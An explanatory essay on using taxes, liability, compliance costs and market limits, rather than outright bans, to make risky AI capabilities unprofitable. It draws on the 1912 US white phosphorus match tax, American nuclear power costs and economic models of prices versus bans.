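# Making a Risky AI Capability Unprofitable Instead of Banning It

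## How raising costs can stop a technology without a ban

A government can drive a dangerous product off the market without banning it, by making it so expensive to supply that firms give it up. Governments and large companies have used this method on products ranging from matches to surveillance software, through taxes, safety conditions, lawsuits, sanctions and refusals to do business. Governments can also use it against particular abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) that worry them, such as identifying a stranger from a photograph or producing fake nude images of real people.

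### The match tax of 1912

The United States used this method against white phosphorus matches, which were common at the time. Factory workers who breathed the phosphorus fumes could develop phosphorus necrosis, a decay of the jawbone that they called "phossy jaw". Investigators visited fifteen of the country's sixteen match factories around 1909. They found more than 150 cases, four of them fatal, according to Emma Ward's 1926 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*.

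European governments had first tried to make the work safer by capping the phosphorus content, prescribing ventilation and separate rooms, and requiring dental inspections, but cases kept appearing. Sweden had regulated its factories since 1870 and still had 27 cases among about 1,100 phosphorus match workers between 1901 and 1905. In 1906 seven countries signed a treaty at Berne that banned the matches.

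American reformers wanted a ban too. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) explains why they settled for a tax. No state wanted to act first, for fear that its match makers would move to another state. Congress had no power over business conducted within a single state, but it could tax. The American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group led by academic economists, drafted a bill to tax the matches out of existence. In 1904 the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a similar tax, ten cents a pound on colored margarine, although the defendant argued that it would destroy the industry. The House passed the match bill by 162 votes to 31, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

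The U.S. Congress, in *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), set the tax at two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches then cost about five cents, so the tax came to ten to twenty cents a box, or two to four times the price. Makers also had to register, post a bond of at least $1,000 and put a canceled stamp on every package. A manufacturer who sold unstamped matches risked a fine of up to $1,000 and up to two years in prison for each offense. The tax took effect in July 1913 but did not apply to manufacturers' sales until January 1915. Congress also used its power over foreign trade to ban imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914.

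American firms stopped making the matches, and Ward attributes this to the tax, but other factors contributed. The Diamond Match Company held the patent on a safe substitute, sesquisulphide of phosphorus, so a prohibitive tax on the old match would have given Diamond control of the new one. Diamond offered its competitors licenses. When a congressman asked why they had accepted, their representative answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." The reformers then got President Taft to call on Diamond to abandon the patent, and the Commissioner of Patents canceled it before the bill became law. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, a history of workplace safety, describes the waiver as generous, but the letters that Moss cites show that the company was under considerable pressure. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the substitute and government inspection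 alongside the tax. The case is therefore good evidence that a large enough cost can end a product when firms have something else to make, but weaker evidence for products without a substitute.

### Cost measures, bans, pauses and restraint

A cost measure is a rule or pressure that makes supplying a capability more expensive or less rewarding without forbidding it. A ban makes it unlawful to develop, sell or use the capability, however much the supplier is willing to pay. The Match Act contained both. In 1916 an American manufacturer could lawfully make white phosphorus matches and sell them at home by buying the stamps, but no one could lawfully import them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of historical case studies, contrasts Italy's ban on nuclear power with the United States, where safety rules left plants legal but made them much more expensive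 to build.

A cost measure can be severe. The match stamp law made it a crime to supply matches without paying the tax, and Congress kept penalties for white phosphorus match offenses in the tax code until 1976, according to the legal database Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 7267*.

Judges have had to decide when a charge amounts to a ban. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax on firms that employed children. The Court acknowledged, in a passage reprinted in *The Conservative Turn*, that it had upheld earlier taxes even though they were heavy enough to make it suspect that Congress meant to destroy the thing taxed. But this tax was different on its face. According to the text in *The Postwar World*, an employer owed the same amount for five hundred children employed for a year as for one child employed for a day, and owed nothing if he did not know the child's age. The justices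 reasoned that a payment that depends on guilty knowledge is a penalty. The match tax, by contrast, rose with every hundred matches, whatever the maker knew or intended.

A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or once a condition is met, such as a completed safety review. A supplier can keep its staff and designs together and wait for it to end. If the supplier instead faces a permanent cost, waiting helps only if the cost is repealed.

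Voluntary restraint is a firm's own decision to hold back a capability that it could still sell at a profit. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" more broadly, for any decision to withhold a technology indefinitely rather than delay it. His cases have very different causes, from nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped over risk and cost, to weather-control programs, which treaties ended. Exit is a supplier's decision to stop offering a capability to some or all customers. The cause of an exit matters a great deal when studying cost measures, because a firm that leaves a losing business may present its decision as a matter of principle.

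Competition also makes it hard for one firm to hold back alone. White phosphorus remained legal and untaxed in fireworks after 1912, and in 1925 a fireworks maker wrote to the Bureau of Labor Statistics that he wanted to stop using it. He had "felt compelled to continue" until his competitors stopped too, and he asked for a federal ban. Other makers also told the Bureau that if one factory gave up phosphorus fireworks, another would make them. A charge on every supplier avoids this problem because no firm loses customers to a rival that escapes the charge.

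### Charging for harm or driving suppliers out

People who impose a cost may have either of two aims, and the tools look the same for both. One aim is to make the supplier pay for the harm it causes. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of the price. Match workers, for example, were not part of the sale between the manufacturer and the customer. If their injuries had come to one cent a box, a one-cent tax would have put that cost into the price. If customers had still wanted the matches at six cents, the manufacturer would have kept making them. Someone who only wants the harm paid for should accept that result.

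The other aim is to make the supplier quit. Here the size of the harm does not fix the charge. The supplier's profit does, since the charge has to exceed it, and every box still sold counts as a failure. The match tax was of this kind, and a tax of this kind raises almost no money when it works. (Economists also have a formal theory of when a price beats a ban, which turns largely on what the regulator does not know.)

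Officials who lose track of which aim they are pursuing can fail at either one. A charge meant to end an activity becomes an ordinary business expense if it is slightly less than the profit, while one meant as fair payment for harm can close a useful business if officials overestimate that harm.

The charges companies actually face can also be too low to deter them. Ward followed three workers with phosphorus necrosis who sought compensation after the match tax took effect. One, a girl who had worked about fifteen months in a fireworks plant and lost a large part of her jaw, won $22,500 in court but settled for $16,500 after an appeal. State officials turned the other two away because the compensation laws did not cover occupational disease. These outcomes gave employers little financial reason to change how they worked.

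### The supplier's decision

Whether a cost measure causes exit depends on a comparison that the supplier makes, in some form, every year. It stays in the market while

*revenue − running cost > compliance cost + (probability of liability × size of liability) + profit lost with closed markets*

The left side is what the firm earns from the product before any cost-raising measure. The first term on the right, compliance cost, is what it costs the firm to meet the legal conditions for selling, through testing, documentation, audits and delay. It also includes taxes like the one on matches. The second term, liability exposure, is the damages, settlements and legal costs the firm can expect if its product does harm or breaks the law. The third term comes from market access limits, which are barriers between a firm and its customers, funds or suppliers, such as sanctions or an app store's refusal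 to carry a product.

A hypothetical vendor sells $100 million of software a year at a running cost of $60 million, for a profit of $40 million. Compliance costs it $15 million a year. It also faces a 10 percent chance each year of a $150 million judgment, an expected cost of $15 million. Losing access to some markets cuts its sales by 30 percent and its profit by the same share, or $12 million.

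| Measures in force | Yearly cost | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40m |
| Compliance | $15m | $25m |
| Liability | $15m | $25m |
| Closed markets | $12m | $28m |
| Compliance and liability | $30m | $10m |
| Compliance and closed markets | $27m | $13m |
| Liability and closed markets | $27m | $13m |
| All three | $42m | −$2m |

The vendor stays in business under any one or two of the measures, but all three together cost more than the product earns, so the vendor exits. A government agency that looked only at its own measure would conclude that the measure had failed, whichever of the three it was.

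The $12 million figure assumes the vendor's running costs shrink along with its sales, but much of a software firm's cost stays the same however many customers it has. If the vendor could cut none of its $60 million in running costs, losing $30 million of sales would reduce its profit by $30 million, and closed markets plus either of the other measures would be enough to force it to exit.

The same audit cost is harder for a smaller vendor to absorb. A vendor half as large, with $50 million in sales and $30 million in running costs, earns $20 million. If an audit regime costs it the same $15 million, it has $5 million left. Losing 30 percent of its original profit ($6 million) would then leave it with a $1 million loss, even without a lawsuit.

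Expected liability is an unusual cost because in most years nobody pays it. With all three measures in force, the vendor makes $13 million in a year without a judgment and loses $137 million in a year with one. Its owners might reasonably estimate the yearly chance of a judgment at 8 percent instead of 10, and at any figure below about 8.7 percent, staying in the market is profitable on average. Owners who plan to sell the company within two years may largely ignore this cost.

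Higher costs can stop a technology before its profit falls to zero, because a firm will leave a profitable product if its engineers could earn more on another one. Match manufacturers had such an alternative once Diamond's patent was gone, since all of them could then legally make the safe match. Only the benefits that a supplier can collect affect this choice, so a technology can be worth a great deal to society and still be easy to push out of the market. AI Impacts makes this point about nuclear power, whose public health benefits reach people who never pay the plant's owner.

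### How suppliers respond

Exit is one response among several, and a supplier will compare it with the others:

- Redesign. The supplier keeps the business and removes the dangerous part, as the match makers did. If the vendor above could halve its chance of a judgment by dropping one feature, its $2 million loss would become a profit of $5.5 million.
- Raising prices. With 30 percent of its sales gone, the vendor still has $70 million of them. A price rise of 3 percent brings in $2.1 million and wipes out the loss, provided that customers stay. The match makers had no such option, since a box would have had to cost at least fifteen cents.
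- Hiding. The supplier skips the conditions and hopes that nobody notices. Congress expected this in 1912. It made concealing matches to evade the tax a crime and required a factory number on every package, and chemists soon developed a quick test to tell white phosphorus from the harmless kinds.
- Relocating. A vendor that moves beyond the reach of the courts removes the liability term and is back to a $13 million profit. Some spyware firms have responded to pressure with new owners and new jurisdictions.
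- Selling only to governments. Public agencies may pay more, and governments can exempt their own purchases from the rules. Some facial recognition vendors now sell mainly to police forces. White phosphorus itself had a large state customer: American use in the First World War had reached 1,006 tons by the armistice, for purposes such as smoke screens and grenades that the match tax did not touch.

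Relocation is a form of leakage, the movement of supply or demand to sellers, countries or users that a measure does not reach. The 1912 import ban was meant to prevent it, since foreign factories could otherwise have supplied the same matches without paying the tax.

The number of vendors that quit is a poor measure of success. A better measure is the amount of harmful use, including use that has moved somewhere less visible. A famous company may quit while three obscure ones take over its customers, and a company that stays but removes the dangerous function may do more good than one that leaves and sells its code.

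By that standard the match tax worked very well in the match factories, where some 3,000 workers had been exposed. It did nothing for the fireworks trade, because it applied only to matches and white phosphorus could still be sold in other products. Only three of the country's 57 fireworks makers used white phosphorus in 1925, but Ward found 14 cases of necrosis among their workers, two of them fatal. She also listed more than twenty children who had died since 1922 after eating the fireworks, which looked like candy. Nothing suggests that the match tax caused this trade to grow.

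Developers leaving the market can also reduce later harm by slowing the technology's improvement. AI Impacts argues that builders of nuclear plants were learning to build them more cheaply until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, which slowed that learning. It warns that parts of its analysis are speculative. The effect should be weakest where a developer can improve a technology in private without selling it.

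## When economics favours a price and when it favours a ban

Congress set the match tax high enough to wipe out the makers' profit. Most economists who study such charges focus instead on making suppliers pay for the harm they cause. Their work also covers cases where a limit or a ban works better than a charge. The best choice depends largely on what officials can find out.

### A tax equal to the harm

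The British economist Arthur Pigou made the case for corrective taxes in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that industrial smoke was one of his examples. A factory owner counts the cost of wages and coal but not the harm the smoke does to the neighbours, and so produces too much smoke. A tax equal to the harm from one more unit of output makes the owner count that harm too.

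Suppose a company identifies strangers from photographs. Each search costs it 50 cents to run and does $3 of harm, on average, to the person in the picture. Without a tax, the company will sell a search to anyone who pays more than 50 cents. With a $3 tax on each search, only customers who value a search at more than $3.50 will buy one. The tax stops searches worth less than their running cost and average harm combined, and officials do not need to know who the customers are, whereas a ban would also stop a search worth $100 to someone.

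The tax works this well only if officials can count the searches and estimate the harm in dollars. The average harm can also be misleading, because a bank checking a customer's identity may do none, while a stalker may do thousands of dollars' worth and gladly pay the extra $3. Faivre and Cen point out that corrective taxes work poorly when the state cannot adjust the charge for factors that make harm more likely.

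The later economist Ronald Coase challenged the assumption that an externality always calls for government action. According to an article from the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, he persuaded economists to study the circumstances of each case instead. Two neighbors may be able to settle a dispute over smoke by bargaining, but people in photographs cannot bargain with a search company, because they usually do not know that anyone has searched for them.

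### Weitzman's comparison

Officials can reduce a harmful activity by charging for it or by limiting how much of it firms may do. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the choice matters only when officials are unsure of some of the costs or benefits. If they know them all, then for any limit there is a charge that makes firms cut back by the same amount, and officials need the same information to set either one correctly.

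In Weitzman's model, each unit of reduction benefits society and costs firms something, and officials do not know exactly how much it costs. They must announce one charge or one limit and live with it until they can revise it. Under a limit, firms make the required cut even if it turns out to be very expensive. Under a charge, they keep cutting until the next unit of reduction would cost more than the charge. They therefore cut less than officials planned when reduction is expensive, and more when it is cheap. Weitzman measured the advantage of a price over a limit as

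*σ² ÷ (2C″²) × (B″ + C″)*

Here σ² is the variance of the error in officials' estimate of what the next unit of reduction costs. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms cut more. B″ is how fast the benefit of the next unit changes as firms cut more, and it is normally negative because early cuts remove the worst of the harm. A positive result favours a price and a negative one favours a limit.

Suppose σ² is 4 and C″ is 2. Officials are then typically wrong about the cost by 2, the square root of 4. Under a charge, firms respond by cutting about one unit more or less than planned. This flexibility saves society 1 on average, because firms cut more when cutting is cheap. But it also makes the amount of harm less predictable, and the resulting loss depends on B″.

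| | Harm rises slowly (B″ = −1) | Harm rises steeply (B″ = −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from flexible cuts | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from unpredictable harm | 0.5 | 3 |
| Advantage of a price | +0.5 | −2 |

The formula gives the same totals. The first part is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Multiplying it by (−1 + 2) gives +0.5, and multiplying it by (−6 + 2) gives −2.

When each extra unit of use does much more damage than the one before, one unit too many adds far more harm than one unit too few avoids. Officials therefore want to be sure of the amount, and only a limit gives them that certainty. Weitzman's examples include a river that is about to become too dirty for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government only offered to pay a set price per flight, too few planes might come.

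A ban is a limit of zero. Steeply rising harm is a reason to set a limit, but not necessarily at zero. If the first few users do little damage and the thousandth does a great deal, the best limit may be a few hundred licenses. Zero is best only if even the first unit does more harm than it is worth, or if officials cannot keep use low once they allow any. Weitzman's formula does not settle this, because he derived it for cases where the best amount is more than none and less than everything. A tax higher than any profit a supplier could plausibly make would also bring use to zero, and officials could set it without knowing the supplier's costs.

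Weitzman also showed that a price performs badly when each unit of reduction costs about the same as the last, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in use. For the slowly rising harm in the table, lowering C″ from 2 to 0.5 changes the price's advantage from +0.5 to −4, so a price is no longer the better choice. A software firm may be in this position, because serving one more customer costs it little and each customer brings in a similar profit. A tax slightly below that profit would change almost nothing, while a tax slightly above it could end all sales.

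A price does better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those who can cut cheaply cut the most and unexpected changes in their costs partly cancel out. With four such producers, the price's advantage in the table's case of steeply rising harm is +0.25 instead of −2. Weitzman warned that the gain from having many producers shrinks if they use similar technology. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they use similar methods, so a price gains less there than among thousands of small firms that build products on those models.

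The formula also leaves out officials' uncertainty about the benefits of reduction, which hurts both tools equally unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. The two could easily be correlated with AI, because a model that turns out to be more capable than expected is likely to be both more profitable to sell and more dangerous if misused. Firms would then cut back least in response to a charge when cutting back matters most. If the shocks to costs and benefits have a covariance (a measure of how far they move together) of 2, the price's advantage in the slowly rising case falls from +0.5 to −0.5.

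Weitzman assumed that officials can measure the activity and that nobody cheats. He acknowledged that measurement could decide the choice between a price and a rule in practice. The pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to meter, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A price requires ongoing measurement, while a rule may require only a pass-or-fail check. Weitzman also did not distinguish permanent damage from repairable damage. Baldursson et al. (2004) repeated the comparison with irreversible decisions and reached different results from those of the simpler model.

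### Paying to do something and breaking a rule

A fine and a tax can cost a firm the same amount and still affect it differently. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as a payment for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something the law forbids. Under a price, the firm's total payment rises gradually as it does more of the activity, whereas a sanction adds a sudden cost when the firm breaks the law.

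Suppose the law requires a company that sells a risky tool to check the identity of 95 percent of its buyers, with a $1 million fine for checking fewer. A company that checks 94 percent pays the whole fine, so almost every company will check 95 percent or slightly more. Most would do the same if the fine were $800,000 or $2 million. Officials can therefore get the fine badly wrong without much effect, but they need to choose the required percentage well. If they instead charge $1,000 for each unchecked buyer, each company will decide how many to check, and setting the charge too high or too low will change how many they all check.

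Cooter concluded that officials should use sanctions when they know what conduct they want but cannot value the harm, and prices when they can value the harm but do not know how much care each firm should take. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarizes Cooter's article, adds that prices work especially well when the costs and gains of compliance vary widely among firms. It also notes that most people obey a reasonable standard, so the size of the penalty may matter less than where officials draw the line.

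The child labor tax that the Supreme Court struck down in 1922 worked like a sanction in Cooter's sense, since the amount an employer owed did not rise with the number of children employed. If officials want to eliminate an activity, as with sexual images of children, they can set the limit at zero without estimating the harm of one more image.

### The chance of being caught

Taxes and bans are both weaker when offenders expect not to be caught. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money, and that this expected gain depends on the chance of conviction and the punishment. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine deters such a person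 as much as a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 fine, because both cost $100,000 on average.

A supplier that cares only about profit will treat a poorly enforced ban as a price. If inspectors catch one illegal sale in ten and the fine is $1,000, fines average $100 a sale, and a seller who makes $150 on each sale before fines will keep selling. A tax also depends on enforcement. If a firm owes $100 a sale and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught when it hides a sale, the penalty must exceed $1,000 a sale before paying the tax is cheaper.

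Raising a fine costs the government much less than catching more offenders, so Becker's reasoning seems to favor rare but enormous fines. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Studies of American felonies at the time suggested that offenders responded more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment. In Becker's theory, this means they liked risk. The founders of a small technology firm may behave the same way if investors have put up most of the money. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, which matters most for lawsuits.

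A ban may be easier to enforce than a tax because a single sale proves the offense, whereas a tax inspector has to establish how many sales there were. But a ban may also make the makers of the dangerous tool harder to find, at least if enough customers are willing to buy from them illegally. A lawful business that pays tax keeps accounts, which a criminal one avoids, and Becker noted that people prefer cash for illegal deals because it leaves no record.

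### Which AI harms a tax can reach

Faivre and Cen examined what a government could tax in AI to discourage harm, compensate people who lose out, and pay for oversight. They think taxes have practical advantages, since governments already have the staff and records to collect them and the US Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. Faivre and Cen see taxes as an addition to other rules, not a replacement.

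Their survey covers harms that differ greatly in how easily officials could measure them.

| Harm | Main difficulty for a tax |
|---|---|
| Data centers' use of electricity and water | Meters record total use, but separating AI from other computing is hard, and the harm varies by place |
| Jobs lost to AI | Officials cannot easily tell when AI replaces a worker and when it helps one |
| False information | Damage is spread over many people and hard to trace to particular outputs |
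| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Nobody knows beforehand which abilities attackers will use |
| Loss of privacy, discrimination | Putting a price on a violation implies that it is acceptable |
| Catastrophe | Estimates of its probability and size are speculative |

Electricity and water suit a tax best, because utilities already meter them and the harm grows with use. But what is easiest to meter has little to do with whether a capability is dangerous. Generating a fake nude photograph takes about as much computing power as generating a picture of a landscape, so both would incur about the same electricity tax. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, has the same problem.

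Faivre and Cen would still object to pricing privacy loss and discrimination even if officials could measure the harm perfectly. A firm that can pay for a certain number of violations may weigh them against its profits like any other expense. They think this is wrong in principle for some harms, and that for others no practicable payment could match what the victim loses. Their objection fits Cooter's distinction, since a government that thinks nobody should do something has no reason to sell permission to do it.

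Suppliers could avoid many AI taxes without reducing harm. If a government taxed the tokens that customers buy from an AI company, some firms would run their own models instead, and the company would pay no tax on the computing it used for training. A tax on renting data centers would encourage large firms to build their own. Taxing electricity at the data center would cover training and internal use, but the operator might move to another state or country. Faivre and Cen expect firms to restructure to avoid any tax that begins at a certain model size. They suggest lower taxes for firms whose models do well on safety tests, but warn that firms could learn to pass the tests without making their products much safer.

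When harm is hard to reverse, as with unrestricted access to a powerful model without safeguards, Faivre and Cen recommend charging near the model's development instead of each time someone uses it. An early charge can make a developer reconsider, but it cannot undo a release once the developer has paid and gone ahead. They also suggest taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers as one way to respond to the risks of very large models. Such a tax would raise money, but as they acknowledge, it would apply regardless of whether a model's uses were harmful or useful. And a tax that drove suppliers out, as the match tax did, would stop raising money for oversight.

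### Waiting to learn whether a technology is safe

Officials often do not know how harmful a new technology will be, but they may find out if they wait. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this situation in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, firms in many industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause great damage. People learn more about the danger over time, and some industries may be unable to switch back if the damage appears.

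"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that industries should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first, then faster as people gain confidence in it. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly. A single tax rate for every industry helps but generally does not fully correct this, because some industries are riskier than others.

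These results depend on early use revealing danger before most industries have adopted the technology. Charging riskier industries more also requires officials to know where firms are using it. This would be hard with a general-purpose AI model, since a hospital and an advertising agency may buy the same subscription. Firms in the economic model do not cheat, but a real firm in a heavily taxed industry would have good reason to buy access through a company in another industry.

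In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assumed great uncertainty about the harm that AI algorithms might do to outsiders. They found that neither requiring official approval nor requiring tests was enough to produce the best outcome for society. When testing is cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability for harm comes close, even if developers' losses are capped. This is encouraging for cost measures because the combination does not depend on developers having unlimited money. But it does require tests that find the harm and courts that can trace the damage to the developer, and both may be impossible if the harm comes from what a user later does with a model.

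### When everyone would share the disaster

A firm normally has a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy it, but David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that this reason can disappear in a race. He modeled two rivals trying to be first to release artificial general intelligence, a system that could do all the mental work people can do. The winner takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer the same enormous loss.

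Suppose a release costs $10 billion and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each of two rivals $100 billion. A rival that goes first expects 80 percent of the prize, minus the $10 billion release cost and a $20 billion expected loss from failure. If it waits and the other goes first, it faces the same expected loss but gets no prize. The rival therefore ignores that loss and goes first whenever the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion.

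| Loss to each rival if the system fails | Prize above which a rival goes first | Prize above which going first is profitable | Prize above which release benefits the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $12.5 billion | $262.5 billion | $512.5 billion |

If a disaster would cause a $100 billion loss and the prize is between $12.5 billion and $37.5 billion, a rival goes ahead even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the suicide region. It widens as the potential loss grows, because the smallest prize for which a rival goes first stays the same. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitor has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, it will go first for any prize over $6.25 billion.

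Tan's result assumes that the other rival will release its system anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could prevent the disaster, the size of the loss would matter again. Tan describes a RAND study by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues in which two rivals decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and both can settle on caution when the harm from failure exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result therefore applies mainly to races that nobody expects to stop.

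An ordinary threat to make the winner pay damages does not help if the disaster leaves no one alive to pay them. Tan proposes making developers put up money before release, either in an escrow account held by an independent party or through a catastrophe bond, which pays a specified party if a certain event happens. A developer would lose the money if it released a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong, and would get it back after a safe release. Only the rival that goes first risks the deposit, so the threat no longer cancels out.

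Tan calculated that the deposit should be twice each rival's possible loss, or $200 billion in the example. That deposit would raise the point at which a rival goes first to $62.5 billion, which is also the point at which release begins to benefit the two rivals combined. A $50 billion deposit would raise it only to $25 billion. But Tan's equation treats the deposit as lost only if the system fails, which does not match his proposed rule. If a developer is certain to lose the deposit by releasing without a certificate, $40 billion has the same effect as $200 billion in his equation.

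Either amount could be too much for a company to raise, and Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks deposits are more useful for serious accidents that people survive. A developer might also decide that winning is worth losing the deposit, so Tan recommends that the winner share the prize as well. In the example, promising the loser 40 percent of the prize would have the same effect as the $200 billion deposit.

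This part of Tan's argument also gives the clearest economic reason for a ban. A charge lets any developer willing to pay go ahead, and one is enough to cause a disaster that cannot be undone. Weitzman's smooth curves do not fit a case where the first release could do nearly all the damage. He noted that without the usual assumptions about the shape of costs and benefits, there may be no price that produces the amount officials want.

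A ban would face most of the same practical problems, however. Tan's deposit needs a certifier who can recognize an unsafe system before its release, inspectors who can detect an uncertified one, and authority over every serious competitor in a race he sees as between the United States and China. A ban on unsafe systems would need all of these too. A ban on all such systems, safe or unsafe, would need no certifier, but it would still need the inspectors and the authority, and it would give up whatever good a safe system could do.

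## Compliance costs: when permission becomes too expensive

Tan's deposit would need a certifier who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one before its release. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and power plants already do something similar by letting a firm sell a product once the firm has shown that it meets their conditions. Meeting those conditions costs money, so the conditions act as a cost measure even if nobody intended them to.

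### How conditions on sale reduce supply

Some compliance costs are the same for one customer as for a million, because a firm tests a product and writes its safety file only once. These costs weigh most on small firms, like the smaller of the two vendors in the first section.

Conditions also discourage new products more than existing ones. Suppose a product costs $50,000 to develop and should earn $60,000, and a new rule adds $15,000 in compliance costs. A developer who has not started will drop the idea, since it would now lose $5,000. A developer who has already built it will pay the $15,000 and keep selling, because the $50,000 is already spent.

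Delay is expensive when a firm builds with borrowed money. A $5 billion power plant, paid for in equal yearly amounts borrowed at 8 percent, costs about $6.3 billion with interest if it takes five years to build and about $9.8 billion if it takes fifteen.

Uncertainty about approval adds to the cost. A firm that must spend $100 million before learning whether regulators will approve its product, and that puts its chances at 50%, needs to earn more than $200 million from an approved product to make the attempt worthwhile. Regulators also have reason to hesitate. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, written for AI Impacts, points out that they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

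Conditions can also keep a technology expensive by preventing firms from gaining experience making it. Most products become cheaper as firms make more of them. Engineers measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time total production doubles. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the eighth unit costs about half as much as the first. If conditions stop production after the second unit, the cost never falls that far.

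### American nuclear power

According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American nuclear plants built in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to complete. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants. Pielke takes these figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which uses the "overnight" cost, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay.

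In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody began building another American nuclear plant until 2009, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. In 2017 the owners of one new project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending $9 billion. But most existing plants kept running, and they still produced about 20 percent of the country's electricity in 2019, down from a peak of 23 percent in 1995. High costs stopped companies from building new plants for three decades but had much less effect on the plants they had already built.

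Korzekwa writes that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Lovering and her colleagues recorded a total rise of about that size, so the claim can be right only if regulation caused nearly all of the rise.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides federal cost estimates for one standard plant with a Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase in estimated cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than the physical parts of the plant. In 1988, the compilers of the federal data blamed many causes, including new safety rules, rework on site, designs that kept changing to meet the rules, managers preoccupied with inspections, and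 low morale among workers. Safety rules clearly account for some of the 72 percent, but the data do not show how much.

The team then looked closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed the increase to three causes:

- About 30 percent came from safety inspections and other safety staff interrupting work on site.
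- About 30 percent came from research and redesign, above all a new cooling system that needed a much thicker steel shell.
- About 40 percent came from other losses of productivity on site. In one survey, workers blamed over a quarter of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

The redesign was partly for safety and partly to make the plant simpler to build, so safety accounts for between 30 and 60 percent of the cost increase, or more if the rules also caused some of the lost productivity. If the same shares held for whole plants since the 1960s, safety rules would have raised the cost from $1,000 per kilowatt to between $4,000 and $7,000. Nobody has shown that they do. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in the years studied, and the study starts in 1976, when costs had already been rising for several years. There is good evidence that safety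 rules raised costs substantially, but not that they raised them tenfold.

### Why South Korea's plants became cheaper

Other countries also regulated their reactors, with very different results. Lovering and her colleagues collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors that others had already tested, and a single utility designs, builds and owns all its plants. The Breakthrough Institute suggests that standard designs, several reactors on one site and stable regulation also keep costs down. The institute is a research group that favors nuclear power, and it employed two of the paper's three authors.

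Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and that the original paper ignored problems with the French data. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently checked cost figures from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing. The fall in South Korean costs is therefore less certain than the rise in American costs. But counting interest would probably widen the gap between the two countries, because South Korea has built plants faster than most countries since 1990, while American projects had very long delays.

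The comparison also complicates Korzekwa's argument that American plants stayed expensive because builders got too little practice. Korzekwa relies on *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), which found that costs in seven countries switched from falling to rising in the late 1960s and the 1970s. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American costs rose while builders were gaining practice. Across 107 plants, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, a learning rate of minus 115 percent. Costs also rose within each of the four most common reactor designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

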